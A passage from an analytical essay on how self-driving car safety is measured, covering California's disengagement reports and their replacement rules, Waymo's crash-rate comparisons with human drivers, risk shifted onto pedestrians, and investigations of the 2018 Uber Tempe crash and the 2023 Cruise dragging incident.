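Fleet B's manager wants a better score the following year. The test drivers can't prevent the timeouts, because the car initiates them. They can only intervene less often, so the manager tells them to wait a second longer before taking over, in case the car reacts on its own. At 30 mph, the car travels about 13 metres in that second.

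Suppose that the next year the car drives the same number of miles, has eight more timeouts and is slow to notice two more pedestrians. The first time, the car brakes by itself at the last moment and misses the pedestrian by a metre. The driver never takes over, so there is no disengagement to report. The second time, the car doesn't brake and the driver takes over too late to avoid hitting the pedestrian, which counts as one disengagement.

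Fleet B now has nine disengagements, which raises its score from 10,000 to 11,111 miles. If Fleet A has another year of ten timeouts, Fleet B will rank above it. The company would have to report the crash separately, so it could not hide the injury, but the injury would affect its score no more than a timeout would.

The manager's instruction affected only the interventions that protected pedestrians. The incentive would be similar in any real fleet where the car initiates the harmless disengagements and the driver initiates the urgent ones. Drivers might hesitate to intervene even without an instruction if they knew their employer cared about the score.

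### The companies' criticisms, and a defence

Chris Urmson, then chief executive of the self-driving company Aurora and previously head of Google's self-driving team, told Claims Journal that measuring by disengagement rate creates an "odd incentive" for the drivers in the vehicles. His warning is not evidence that a particular company had acted on that incentive. Brad Templeton (2019) similarly argued in *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop* that the metric pushed companies towards conduct that might be unsafe. He thought the state was measuring the quality of prototypes when the public's interest was in the safety of the testing. A company can test a poor prototype safely if its drivers are alert and quick to intervene, but this measure counts those interventions against the company.

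Other companies objected to what people inferred from the score. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's founder, called the reports "woefully inadequate for most uses beyond those of the DMV" and said it was a myth that disengagements showed whether a car was ready for commercial use. Waymo publicised its own improvement, then said a year later that the metric gave no relevant insight into its system's abilities.

These companies had an interest in discrediting a measure that could embarrass them. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in autonomous vehicles, told Claims Journal that some of their objections were valid but others seemed disingenuous, because the companies were not adequately explaining the circumstances of each disengagement. The rule already required them to explain those circumstances. Fuller explanations would have let someone who read every entry tell a timeout from a near-miss.

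The main defence of the reports was that the public had little other information about the technology. Claims Journal called them the only standardised measure of it available to the American public. Arizona and Florida attracted testing partly because they did not require such disclosures. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says researchers studied the Californian data partly because it was relatively accessible, but that it contained only mileage and very basic information about each disengagement.

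The defence is a good argument for requiring companies to disclose something, but a lack of better data did not make the score a measure of danger to other people. The reports did show who was testing, on what kinds of road and how much. They could also reveal a trend within one company if it kept its roads and its way of counting the same.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) showed that better data was possible. It described every actual contact between Waymo's cars and anything else over 6.1 million miles, and every takeover that, according to the company's simulations, prevented a collision with another road user. In the two-fleet example, such a report would have separated Fleet B's near-misses from the timeouts. But it depends on the company's own simulations, and Waymo published it voluntarily.

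### Why the DMV abolished the reports

In 2024 a state bill, *CA AB3061*, proposed extending disengagement reporting to deployed fleets. The California DMV's draft rules of April 2025 still included disengagement reports, but the DMV dropped them after the industry objected. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the final rules, which replaced the draft rules on 28 April 2026.

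According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, companies told the department that disengagements often happened for routine or discretionary reasons and had "the least direct nexus with safety" of the available metrics. The DMV agreed and said that the reports had not provided meaningful safety insights.

The statement's account of the old rule is questionable, though. The rule's text required companies to report only failures and takeovers needed for safety, but the statement says they had to report any deactivation of the self-driving mode, including routine and precautionary ones. If companies were reporting routine events, the DMV could have enforced the definition of a disengagement or tightened it.

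### What replaced them

The new rules require six kinds of report. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers reports for test cars, and its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers reports for deployed fleets. The reports required can depend on the car's level of automation. Level 3 cars, unlike Level 4 and 5 cars, need someone in the driver's seat who is ready to take over.

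| Report | What triggers it | Permits covered | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | A person takes over because a malfunction prevents the car from driving reliably | Testing with a driver; deployment at Level 3 | The car's performance |
| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve or drive it | Driverless testing; deployment at Levels 4 and 5 | The car's performance and some effects on others |
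| Hard braking | The car brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 seconds and slows by at least 3 m/s, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Testing with or without a driver | The car's performance |
| Noncompliance notices | A police officer alleges that the car broke a traffic law | All testing and deployment | The car's performance, with a flag for danger to others |
| Mileage | Any driving in self-driving mode | All testing and deployment | Neither, but it turns counts into rates |
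| Crashes | A crash that companies must report under the federal order of June 2025 | All testing and deployment | Effects on others and on passengers |

The system failure report is the closest successor to the disengagement report. It fixes one weakness by requiring companies to report every system failure, whatever their simulations predict would have happened. It also sets categories for the causes, including software, hardware, weather and the actions of other road users.

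But the new rule may miss the interventions that matter most to pedestrians. The DMV says that a test driver's takeover counts only if it responds to a system failure, which the rules define as a malfunction. Suppose Fleet B's software worked exactly as designed, but its engineers had wrongly assumed that pedestrians always pause at the kerb. The company could argue that nothing had malfunctioned and leave out both near-misses. It would then report eight failures, while Fleet A, which had endangered nobody, would report ten. The DMV might reject that argument, because the definition also covers driving that is "degraded or inhibited". Still, the rule shares ISO 26262's focus on malfunctions.

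The hard-braking report would not include Fleet B's near-misses either, because it covers braking by the car itself and in both cases the driver braked. The DMV restricted the report to roads with limits of 35 mph or more because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision there, and because it did not want to penalise cars for sensible stops. This excludes many of the slower streets where people walk. Unlike Khlaaf's lane-change requirement, the report measures the self-driving car's own braking, not another driver's. The company must say what the car was braking for, such as another vehicle or a vulnerable road user, and how far away it was, but not what happened to the driver behind. Deployed fleets do not have to file regular braking reports, although a company applying for its first deployment permit must submit those from the previous year.

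Immobilisation reports go furthest in asking about people outside the car, other than in a crash. A company must say how many minutes the car was stopped and whether it was:

- blocking an active emergency vehicle, or a police or fire station
- interfering with the scene of an active emergency
- on rail tracks
- one of several of the company's cars immobilised at the same time within 50 metres of each other.

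This report will therefore record a driverless car that stops in front of a fire engine and cannot continue, even if nobody is injured. But a car that blocks a fire engine for two minutes and then drives on by itself does not meet the definition of an immobilisation. The report also has no entry for a bus passenger or wheelchair user whose way the car blocked.

From 1 July 2026, police, who do not work for the company, could issue noncompliance notices. An officer can mark a notice for priority review if the car's driving seemed to endanger others, and the company must then send it to the DMV within 24 hours instead of 72. According to the Assembly's briefing, the rules specify no penalties for a notice. The DMV can, however, restrict part of a company's operations under the new rules. In November 2026 it barred Waymo from state freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California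 bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

It is too early to judge how well the new reports work. Companies only had to start reporting system failures, immobilisations, braking and mileage for test cars in late August 2026, 120 days after the rules took effect. They must also now report crashes and mileage for deployed fleets, so the DMV can calculate a crash rate for the driving that the disengagement reports left out.

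## Crash rates as a direct measure of harm

The most direct alternative to counting disengagements is to count crashes that injure people and compare that number with how many human drivers would have had over the same distance. An injured pedestrian then counts as much as an injured passenger, whatever the company's specification covers. Waymo now has enough data for this comparison. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and it reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had.

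### Federal crash reports

The counts come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Since 2021, its Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which a car's automation was on within 30 seconds of the crash. At first, any physical contact counted as a crash, so companies reported events such as a parking gate's arm touching a car. An amendment in June 2025 set a minimum amount of property damage for reporting, close to the thresholds for police reports. Companies must still report every crash in which someone alleges an injury.

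According to the California State Assembly's briefing of June 2026, companies had reported 218 crashes with injuries since 2021, along with two deaths. Of the 218 crashes, 183 caused only minor injuries and seven caused serious ones. Researchers need mileage to turn these counts into rates, but the order does not require companies to report it. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Other companies release very limited figures or none (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*).

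*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types instead of the rates, so it can include every company that files reports. But the mix can mislead readers about who is in danger. Suppose injuries in a city fall from 100 to 20, and pedestrian injuries fall from 10 to 4. Pedestrians' share of injuries doubles from 10% to 20%, even though 60% fewer of them are hurt.

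### How many miles are enough

Deaths are the gravest harm, but they are so rare that measuring them takes an enormous amount of driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it is less deadly than human drivers.

Let r be the human death rate per mile. A fleet with the same rate has a chance of about 1 − r of driving one mile without a death, and (1 − r)ⁿ of driving n miles without one. Because r is tiny, this is almost exactly e^(−rn). To conclude with confidence C that the fleet's death rate is below r, researchers need this chance to be no more than 1 − C. Setting the two equal gives

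n = −ln(1 − C) / r

For 95% confidence, C is 0.95 and −ln(0.05) is about 3. Kalra and Paddock used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

A fleet safer than human drivers could easily fail this test. If its true death rate were half the human rate, the expected number of deaths over 275 million miles would be 1.5, and the chance of none would be only 22%. After one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same conclusion, and after two deaths about 578 million.

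Less severe outcomes happen more often, so researchers can measure their rates with fewer miles of driving. The table applies the formula to the human crash rates Waymo uses for its own cities, with the national death rate for comparison.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Death (national rate) | 0.0109 | 275 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
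| Crash in which an airbag opens | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |

A fleet that has some crashes needs more miles than this, but *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* notes that the number falls as the difference between the fleet's crash rate and that of human drivers grows. This is why Waymo can report a statistically significant reduction in serious injuries, but says it hasn't driven enough to analyse deaths separately. Injuries therefore have to serve as a proxy for deaths. They are a much closer proxy than disengagements, although a fleet could in principle have few minor crashes and an occasional catastrophic one.

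### The human baseline

Waymo takes its human baseline from police records in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.

The human baseline counts crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles has done as well as they have, but it would look twice as bad if researchers compared its rate with the number of human crashes per mile.

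Waymo also has to allow for crashes that drivers never report. NHTSA estimates that police do not hear about 32% of crashes with injuries, so Waymo counts every 68 in the police records as 100. Without this correction, the estimate for human drivers over Waymo's mileage would fall from 1,023 injury crashes to about 696, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the figures for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

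Waymo also adjusts for location. Crash rates are generally higher in dense districts, so it gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. This seems fairer than a city average, since a robotaxi that drives mainly downtown encounters more pedestrians than a commuter from the suburbs does. The adjustment does not account for time of day, because the human mileage data is available only as an annual average.

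### Results by severity and road user

The table shows Waymo's results up to June 2026, including crashes regardless of who was at fault. The 95% intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crash counts but not for uncertainty in the human baseline.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% | 79–85% |
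| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury, involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

The three serious crashes may be an undercount, because Waymo classifies severity from police reports and leaves a crash out of this category if it cannot get the report in time. Even if the true number were ten, the reduction would still be 83%.

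*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by Waymo's researchers, reported similar results over 56.7 million miles. It found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with an interval of 87% to 99%, and no statistically significant increase in any type of crash. In Waymo's summary of the paper, the reductions were 92% for pedestrians and 82% for cyclists.

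The federal reports record only the worst injury in each crash, so a crash that hurts four people counts the same as a crash that hurts one. In September 2026, Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries, a number taken from the 841 fewer injury crashes in its data. Counting one person per crash is cautious, but 841 is a central estimate of the crashes avoided, not a minimum. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the estimate would be about 514.

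Insurance claims provide a measure of harm that doesn't depend on police records. Di Lillo and colleagues, from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, studied third-party liability claims over 25.3 million miles. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving the latest generation of cars. Waymo's advantage therefore doesn't come mainly from comparing new cars with old ones.

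### An outside check

Waymo took part in all of these studies. Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, and used a different method. They still had to rely on Waymo for its mileage data, and two of them had worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such studies.

Teoh and colleagues removed trivial crashes from the robotaxi figures instead of adding unreported ones to the human figures. They started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 and merged duplicates to get 977 incidents. After excluding those that happened off public roads, were not really crashes, or occurred while a person was driving, they had 736 with usable descriptions. They judged from each description whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159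 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars without a driver.

Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%). The rate of crashes known to have caused injury was 81% lower. There were no fatal crashes, but this is weak evidence of a lower death rate. At the human rate in the same study, about one would have been expected, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

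The study provides much less information about pedestrians and cyclists. Only one of the 64 crashes involved a pedestrian, which gives Waymo a rate 0.24 times the human rate, with an interval of 0.03 to 1.69. Three crashes involved cyclists, which gives a rate 1.19 times the human rate, with an interval of 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's true rate of crashes with cyclists could therefore have been less than half the human rate or more than three times it.

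The choice of baseline also matters more for these groups. Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas, so their San Francisco figures include Oakland, where Waymo did not operate. At their rate for human drivers, about 14 crashes with cyclists would be expected over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, while Waymo's baseline gives 65 injury crashes. Waymo had nine, and the difference between nine and 14 could easily be chance. Its seven pedestrian crashes would still be well below the 23 expected. The lower baseline is probably too low for a fair comparison, because it includes quieter suburbs and leaves out unreported crashes. Still, the evidence of a benefit is stronger for pedestrians than for cyclists.

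Some of the overall reduction in injuries comes from cars being empty. Of the 64 Waymo cars, 31 were empty, and 81% of the empty cars' crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied cars. The figures for pedestrians and cyclists don't have this bias, since an empty car can injure them too.

Empty cars still add to the traffic that pedestrians face. According to the Assembly's briefing, Waymo's cars carried passengers for about 53% of their Californian miles between 2023 and September 2025. If that share were the same everywhere, Waymo's reduction in pedestrian injury crashes would be about 86% per mile with a passenger, rather than 93% per mile driven.

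In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, concluded that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The result applies to Waymo and the cities it operated in. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* found that in San Francisco, Cruise's driverless cars crashed at a higher rate than Waymo's.

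### When the total falls but some people are worse off

Many people in the car industry judge driverless cars by "positive risk balance", meaning that they cause less harm overall than human drivers. A report for Germany's transport ministry included this as only one of several conditions. Another was that a car facing an unavoidable crash should not choose its victims by their personal characteristics. Koopman and Widen say the industry usually focuses on positive risk balance alone, and that both Waymo and Cruise made it their main criterion when telling the public about safety.

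Koopman and Widen think crash rates are inadequate on their own as a measure of harm, partly because human and driverless driving are hard to compare fairly. Another complication they list is "risk transfer", in which danger moves from some people to others. Their hypothetical example is a technology that halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths.

Suppose human drivers in a city injure 100 people a year, 10 of them pedestrians. Robotaxis then replace the human drivers, and injuries fall to 60 a year, 15 of them to pedestrians. The risk balance is positive, with 40 fewer injuries. Injuries to people in vehicles, including the robotaxis' customers, have halved from 90 to 45, but injuries to pedestrians, who never chose to take part, have risen by half.

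The rise in pedestrian injuries would also be harder to detect than the fall in the total. A drop from 100 to 60 is too large to plausibly be due to chance. But with 15 pedestrian injuries in a year, the 95% interval is about 8 to 25, which includes the original 10. If the same rates continued for another year, there would be 30 pedestrian injuries instead of 20, and the interval would only just exclude the old rate. A regulator who looked for statistical significance could therefore approve the robotaxis based on the total a year before having firm evidence that they were hurting more pedestrians.

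Waymo's data shows no such transfer to pedestrians or cyclists. Both groups had far fewer injury crashes than expected with human drivers. Pedestrians were involved in 4% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 9% of those expected with human drivers, and cyclists in 5%, compared with 6%.

The smallest improvement was in rear-end crashes. Waymo had 88 with injuries, against 169 expected, a reduction of 48%. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human drivers' cars, although the uncertainty interval includes no reduction. People driving behind a Waymo may therefore have gained less than others, but there is no sign in the data that they are worse off.

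A shift of harm from one group to another would be visible only if the records distinguished the groups. Teoh and colleagues left scooters and similar devices out of their comparison by crash type because they could not identify them in the police data. Waymo's published categories have no separate entry for wheelchair users or children. If a fleet became better at avoiding most pedestrians but worse at avoiding people in wheelchairs, the pedestrian total would probably still fall.

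Waymo's comparison also includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car. Suppose a Waymo car stops in a cycle lane, and a van hits a cyclist who is swerving round the car. Waymo might have to report the crash to NHTSA if someone alleged that its car had contributed, but would exclude it from the comparison. The exclusion is consistent with how police count vehicles in crashes between human drivers, so it doesn't bias the comparison in an obvious way. But a driverless car that often caused crashes without being touched would look safer than it was.

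### New software, new roads and the time before launch

Waymo changes its software over time, but its main results combine all its driverless miles to date. Suppose a new version had twice as many injury crashes per mile as the previous one. Over its first 10 million miles, it would have about 13 injury crashes instead of 7, but the overall reduction would still round to 82%.

Analysing the new version separately would help but take time. Waymo has had one injury crash involving a pedestrian for roughly every 39 million miles, a distance it covers in about ten weeks at its average pace in the first half of 2026. If an update doubled the danger to pedestrians, the company would expect two such crashes in those ten weeks instead of one, and it could not tell the extra crash from bad luck. Waymo says it relies on other methods, including a safety case, to decide whether each new version is safe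 to release, and uses crash data afterwards to check that those methods worked.

The results also do not apply to other kinds of road. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so it could not have shown whether the cars were safe on the freeways that California barred them from in November 2026.

Before a driverless service opens, there are no driverless crashes to count. A company can test with a driver on board, but the driver will prevent some crashes, so the crash rate measures the driver and the software together. To measure the software alone, the company has to send out cars without drivers, and other road users bear part of the risk.

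Companies can partly fill the gap with simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is useful, but it comes from situations that human drivers got wrong, and driverless cars may make mistakes that people do not.

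Waiting for certainty can also do harm, because people continue to die in crashes with human drivers. Waymo cites a RAND modelling study which found that introducing self-driving cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That is a strong argument against demanding 275 million miles in advance. But it assumes that the first cars are slightly safer, which we can't establish from crash rates until the cars are on the road.

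Even a perfect crash rate would leave out harm without a collision, such as a delayed fire engine.

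## Crash investigations: Tempe, San Francisco and Key Largo

A crash rate shows how often a fleet hurts people, but not why any one crash happened. Investigators can reconstruct a single crash second by second and trace it to decisions that engineers and managers made months earlier. In Tempe, San Francisco and Key Largo, cars that were at least partly driving themselves hurt people outside the car. In each case, we can ask what the company required its system to do, whether the system did it, and what provision the company had made for the person who was hurt.

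### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo SUV hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The Volvo was a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. Uber's self-driving software was in control, and a test driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The agency investigates transport accidents to find their causes and does not assign blame. Its investigators depended on Uber for the log of what the software had done, but they could check the car's movements against Volvo's recorders. The table follows the log from the first detection.

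| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software took Herzberg for | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary; not in the way |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the way |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating several times | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
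| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the way |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, with no room left to steer round; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; an alarm sounds and the car plans to slow down gently |
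| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | The test driver takes the wheel |

The car was already slowing slightly for an upcoming right turn. The test driver did not brake until 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, when she was about 350 feet away, but the software predicted her path wrongly. It based each prediction on an object's past positions and a goal typical of its type, such as staying in lane for a vehicle. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded the past positions and treated the object as new. Herzberg was walking across the road, but after most of these changes the software treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough to give her a direction, the software treated her as travelling along the lane with the traffic.

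The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and even a correct classification might not have been enough. The software assigned pedestrians a goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing only from the person's observed movement, and only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

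### The braking delay

By 1.2 seconds before impact, preventing the crash would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had set a limit of 7 metres per second squared, although the car could brake at about 9 on that road. In an emergency that called for more than the limit, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the driver when this delay began. After the delay, the car would brake if it could still prevent the crash within the limit. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gently. It would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

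According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because the software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and the company did not want the car to make extreme manoeuvres in response. Uber relied on the test driver to deal with real hazards.

Uber limited how quickly the car's deceleration could increase to 5 metres per second cubed. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact under that limit, without the delay, it would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39. Uber later raised the limit to 20, which by the same calculation would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph and given her a much better chance of surviving. The more serious failure came in the four seconds before the car could have started braking, when the software had detected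 her but did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

The Volvo had factory-fitted emergency braking that could recognise pedestrians, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the self-driving software was in control. The two companies said their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The factory system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

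Those simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests cars, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo to decide which system's commands should take priority, so the technical conflict was solvable.

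### Who was supposed to protect people crossing the road

The software reported no faults during the trip and followed its design, including when it held off braking. Switching off Volvo's emergency braking did not breach any federal safety standard, because none required cars to have it. A tester checking the car against its specification could have watched the whole sequence and found nothing to report about the braking.

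Uber knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. Its test drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and their training used motorised dummies on a closed course to simulate them. Uber's fleet had also driven this route about 50,000 times. The company had therefore recognised the need to protect someone like Herzberg, but had left that to the driver. In Zave and Jackson's relation, the false assumption in K was that the driver would be watching.

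The site gave some warning that people might cross there. The wide strip between the two carriageways had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a path leading to the kerb, and signs telling people to use the crosswalk 380 feet away. The city counted 66 pedestrians there in one day that June, although a concert nearby probably raised the number. But the stretch had no recorded pedestrian injuries in ten years, so a risk assessment based only on crash records would have shown no problem there.

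The NTSB listed Herzberg's conduct among the contributing factors. She crossed where Arizona law prohibited it, in front of an approaching car, and her blood contained a high level of methamphetamine. But Arizona law also requires drivers to take due care to avoid "any pedestrian on any roadway", and Uber's software recognised a narrower group of people than the law protected.

After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it could assign any pedestrian the goal of crossing the road and keep an object's past positions when its label changed. Uber also removed the braking delay and let the car brake hard to reduce the force of an impact. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds ahead and stopped the car in time. This shows that a better design was possible. It is weaker evidence that the software would avoid hitting another unusual pedestrian,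 because the engineers who wrote it already knew how this crash had happened.

### The test driver and Uber's supervision

Phone records show that a television programme was streaming on the test driver's phone throughout the trip. The driver looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds on the same part of Mill Avenue during the previous lap. The last glance began six seconds before the impact and ended about one second before it.

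An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and from then on Herzberg was in the area that a driver would normally scan. Stopping would have taken 2.1 seconds at full braking. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond.

The agency found that such inattention was predictable. People are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and research in fields such as aviation and air traffic control has found that they get worse when failures are rare. Psychologists call this automation complacency. By making failures rarer, each improvement in the software can make the human backup less reliable.

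Uber had made the driver's task harder a few months earlier. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record what the software did. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, who recorded events on a tablet. Uber told investigators that this let it put more test cars on the road. The change also meant that there was no colleague in the car who might have noticed a driver watching television.

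Each car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its disciplinary rules made using a phone at the wheel a dismissal offence. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked the recordings of the driver in the Tempe crash.

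That driver had earned a performance bonus for the last quarter of 2017. NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* lists three criteria for the bonus: professionalism, collaboration, and initiative or ownership. None of them required anyone to check whether the driver watched the road.

The group had a technical team for system safety, but no separate division or manager for operational safety and no formal safety plan. The head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management, also did the safety manager's job. At least one manager had raised concerns, and *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) describes a warning sent to executives days before the crash.

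In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) use the Tempe crash to argue that AI safety researchers should study how organisations put safety measures into practice, as well as how the technology fails. They point out that a test car is expected to fail, so the measures around it matter most. The evidence from Tempe supports this. But they go too far in saying that the NTSB declared Uber's inadequate safety culture the official cause. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of protection against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to the company's safety culture. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

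The legal consequences fell mainly on the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, which settled with Herzberg's family. Arizona suspended the company's testing eight days after the crash. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, it put two people in each car, added a camera system that alerted inattentive drivers, and limited the cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

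### Did performance targets shape the design?

Several press reports suggested that Uber had compromised safety to reduce interventions and make the ride smoother. The evidence that Uber had such targets is good. *The New York Times* obtained 100 pages of company documents and spoke to two people familiar with the Arizona operation. *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018), a reprint of the newspaper's article, says that Uber was having trouble meeting a target of 13 miles per intervention. Waymo averaged nearly 5,600 miles per intervention in California, though companies counted interventions differently.

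Uber also measured comfort. Documents leaked in 2017 showed that it tracked the miles between "bad experiences", which included harsh braking, according to IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention*. Braking hard to avoid hitting a pedestrian could therefore worsen the car's score on this measure.

Staff were also under pressure to impress Dara Khosrowshahi, who had become Uber's chief executive in 2017 and had considered closing the self-driving operation. The Arizona team wanted to give him a ride without human intervention, according to the *Times* report quoted by Boing Boing (2018). Staff planned the ride for around April 2018.

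Business Insider is the main source for the claim that these pressures led Uber to restrict the car's braking. It interviewed seven current and former employees and saw internal emails. In November 2017, a member of the product team asked engineers, in a document, for no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a demonstration planned for the end of the year. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency. In *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, Matousek and Bort attribute the decision partly to a desire to impress Khosrowshahi.

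The timing suggests that the comfort target may have influenced the braking decision, but the email gives a different reason. The engineers wrote that sudden manoeuvres could be dangerous if the test driver did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention. This fits what Uber later told the NTSB about false alarms. The two motives are compatible, since a car that doesn't brake hard for shadows is both safer for the driver behind and more comfortable for the passenger. Without a document that links the comfort target to the braking decision, nobody outside the company can tell how much the target contributed.

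Business Insider also wrongly reported that the car could not brake hard in an emergency at all. The NTSB's later, more detailed account shows that the car could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared after the one-second delay, if that would prevent the crash.

The intervention target has even less to do with the crash on Mill Avenue. Uber acknowledged in its safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". But this driver did not see Herzberg and then hesitate to take over in order to improve a score. The target may have influenced the decisions about staffing and mileage that made it more likely a driver would not be watching the road, but the published evidence does not establish this.

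Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'* reports that Khosrowshahi later told staff several times that "we have screwed up". He was answering questions about the unit's culture, and his answer does not confirm the specific claim about braking.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The human driver fled. The sequence that followed had four steps:

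1. The Cruise car braked hard but hit the woman.
2. It came to a stop.
3. It then set off again to pull over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph.
4. It stopped for good with her pinned underneath.

She survived with serious injuries.

Whether Cruise's car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian is debatable. Koopman and Widen say it could arguably have driven more defensively. But it could have avoided dragging her, because it had already stopped and only had to stay where it was.

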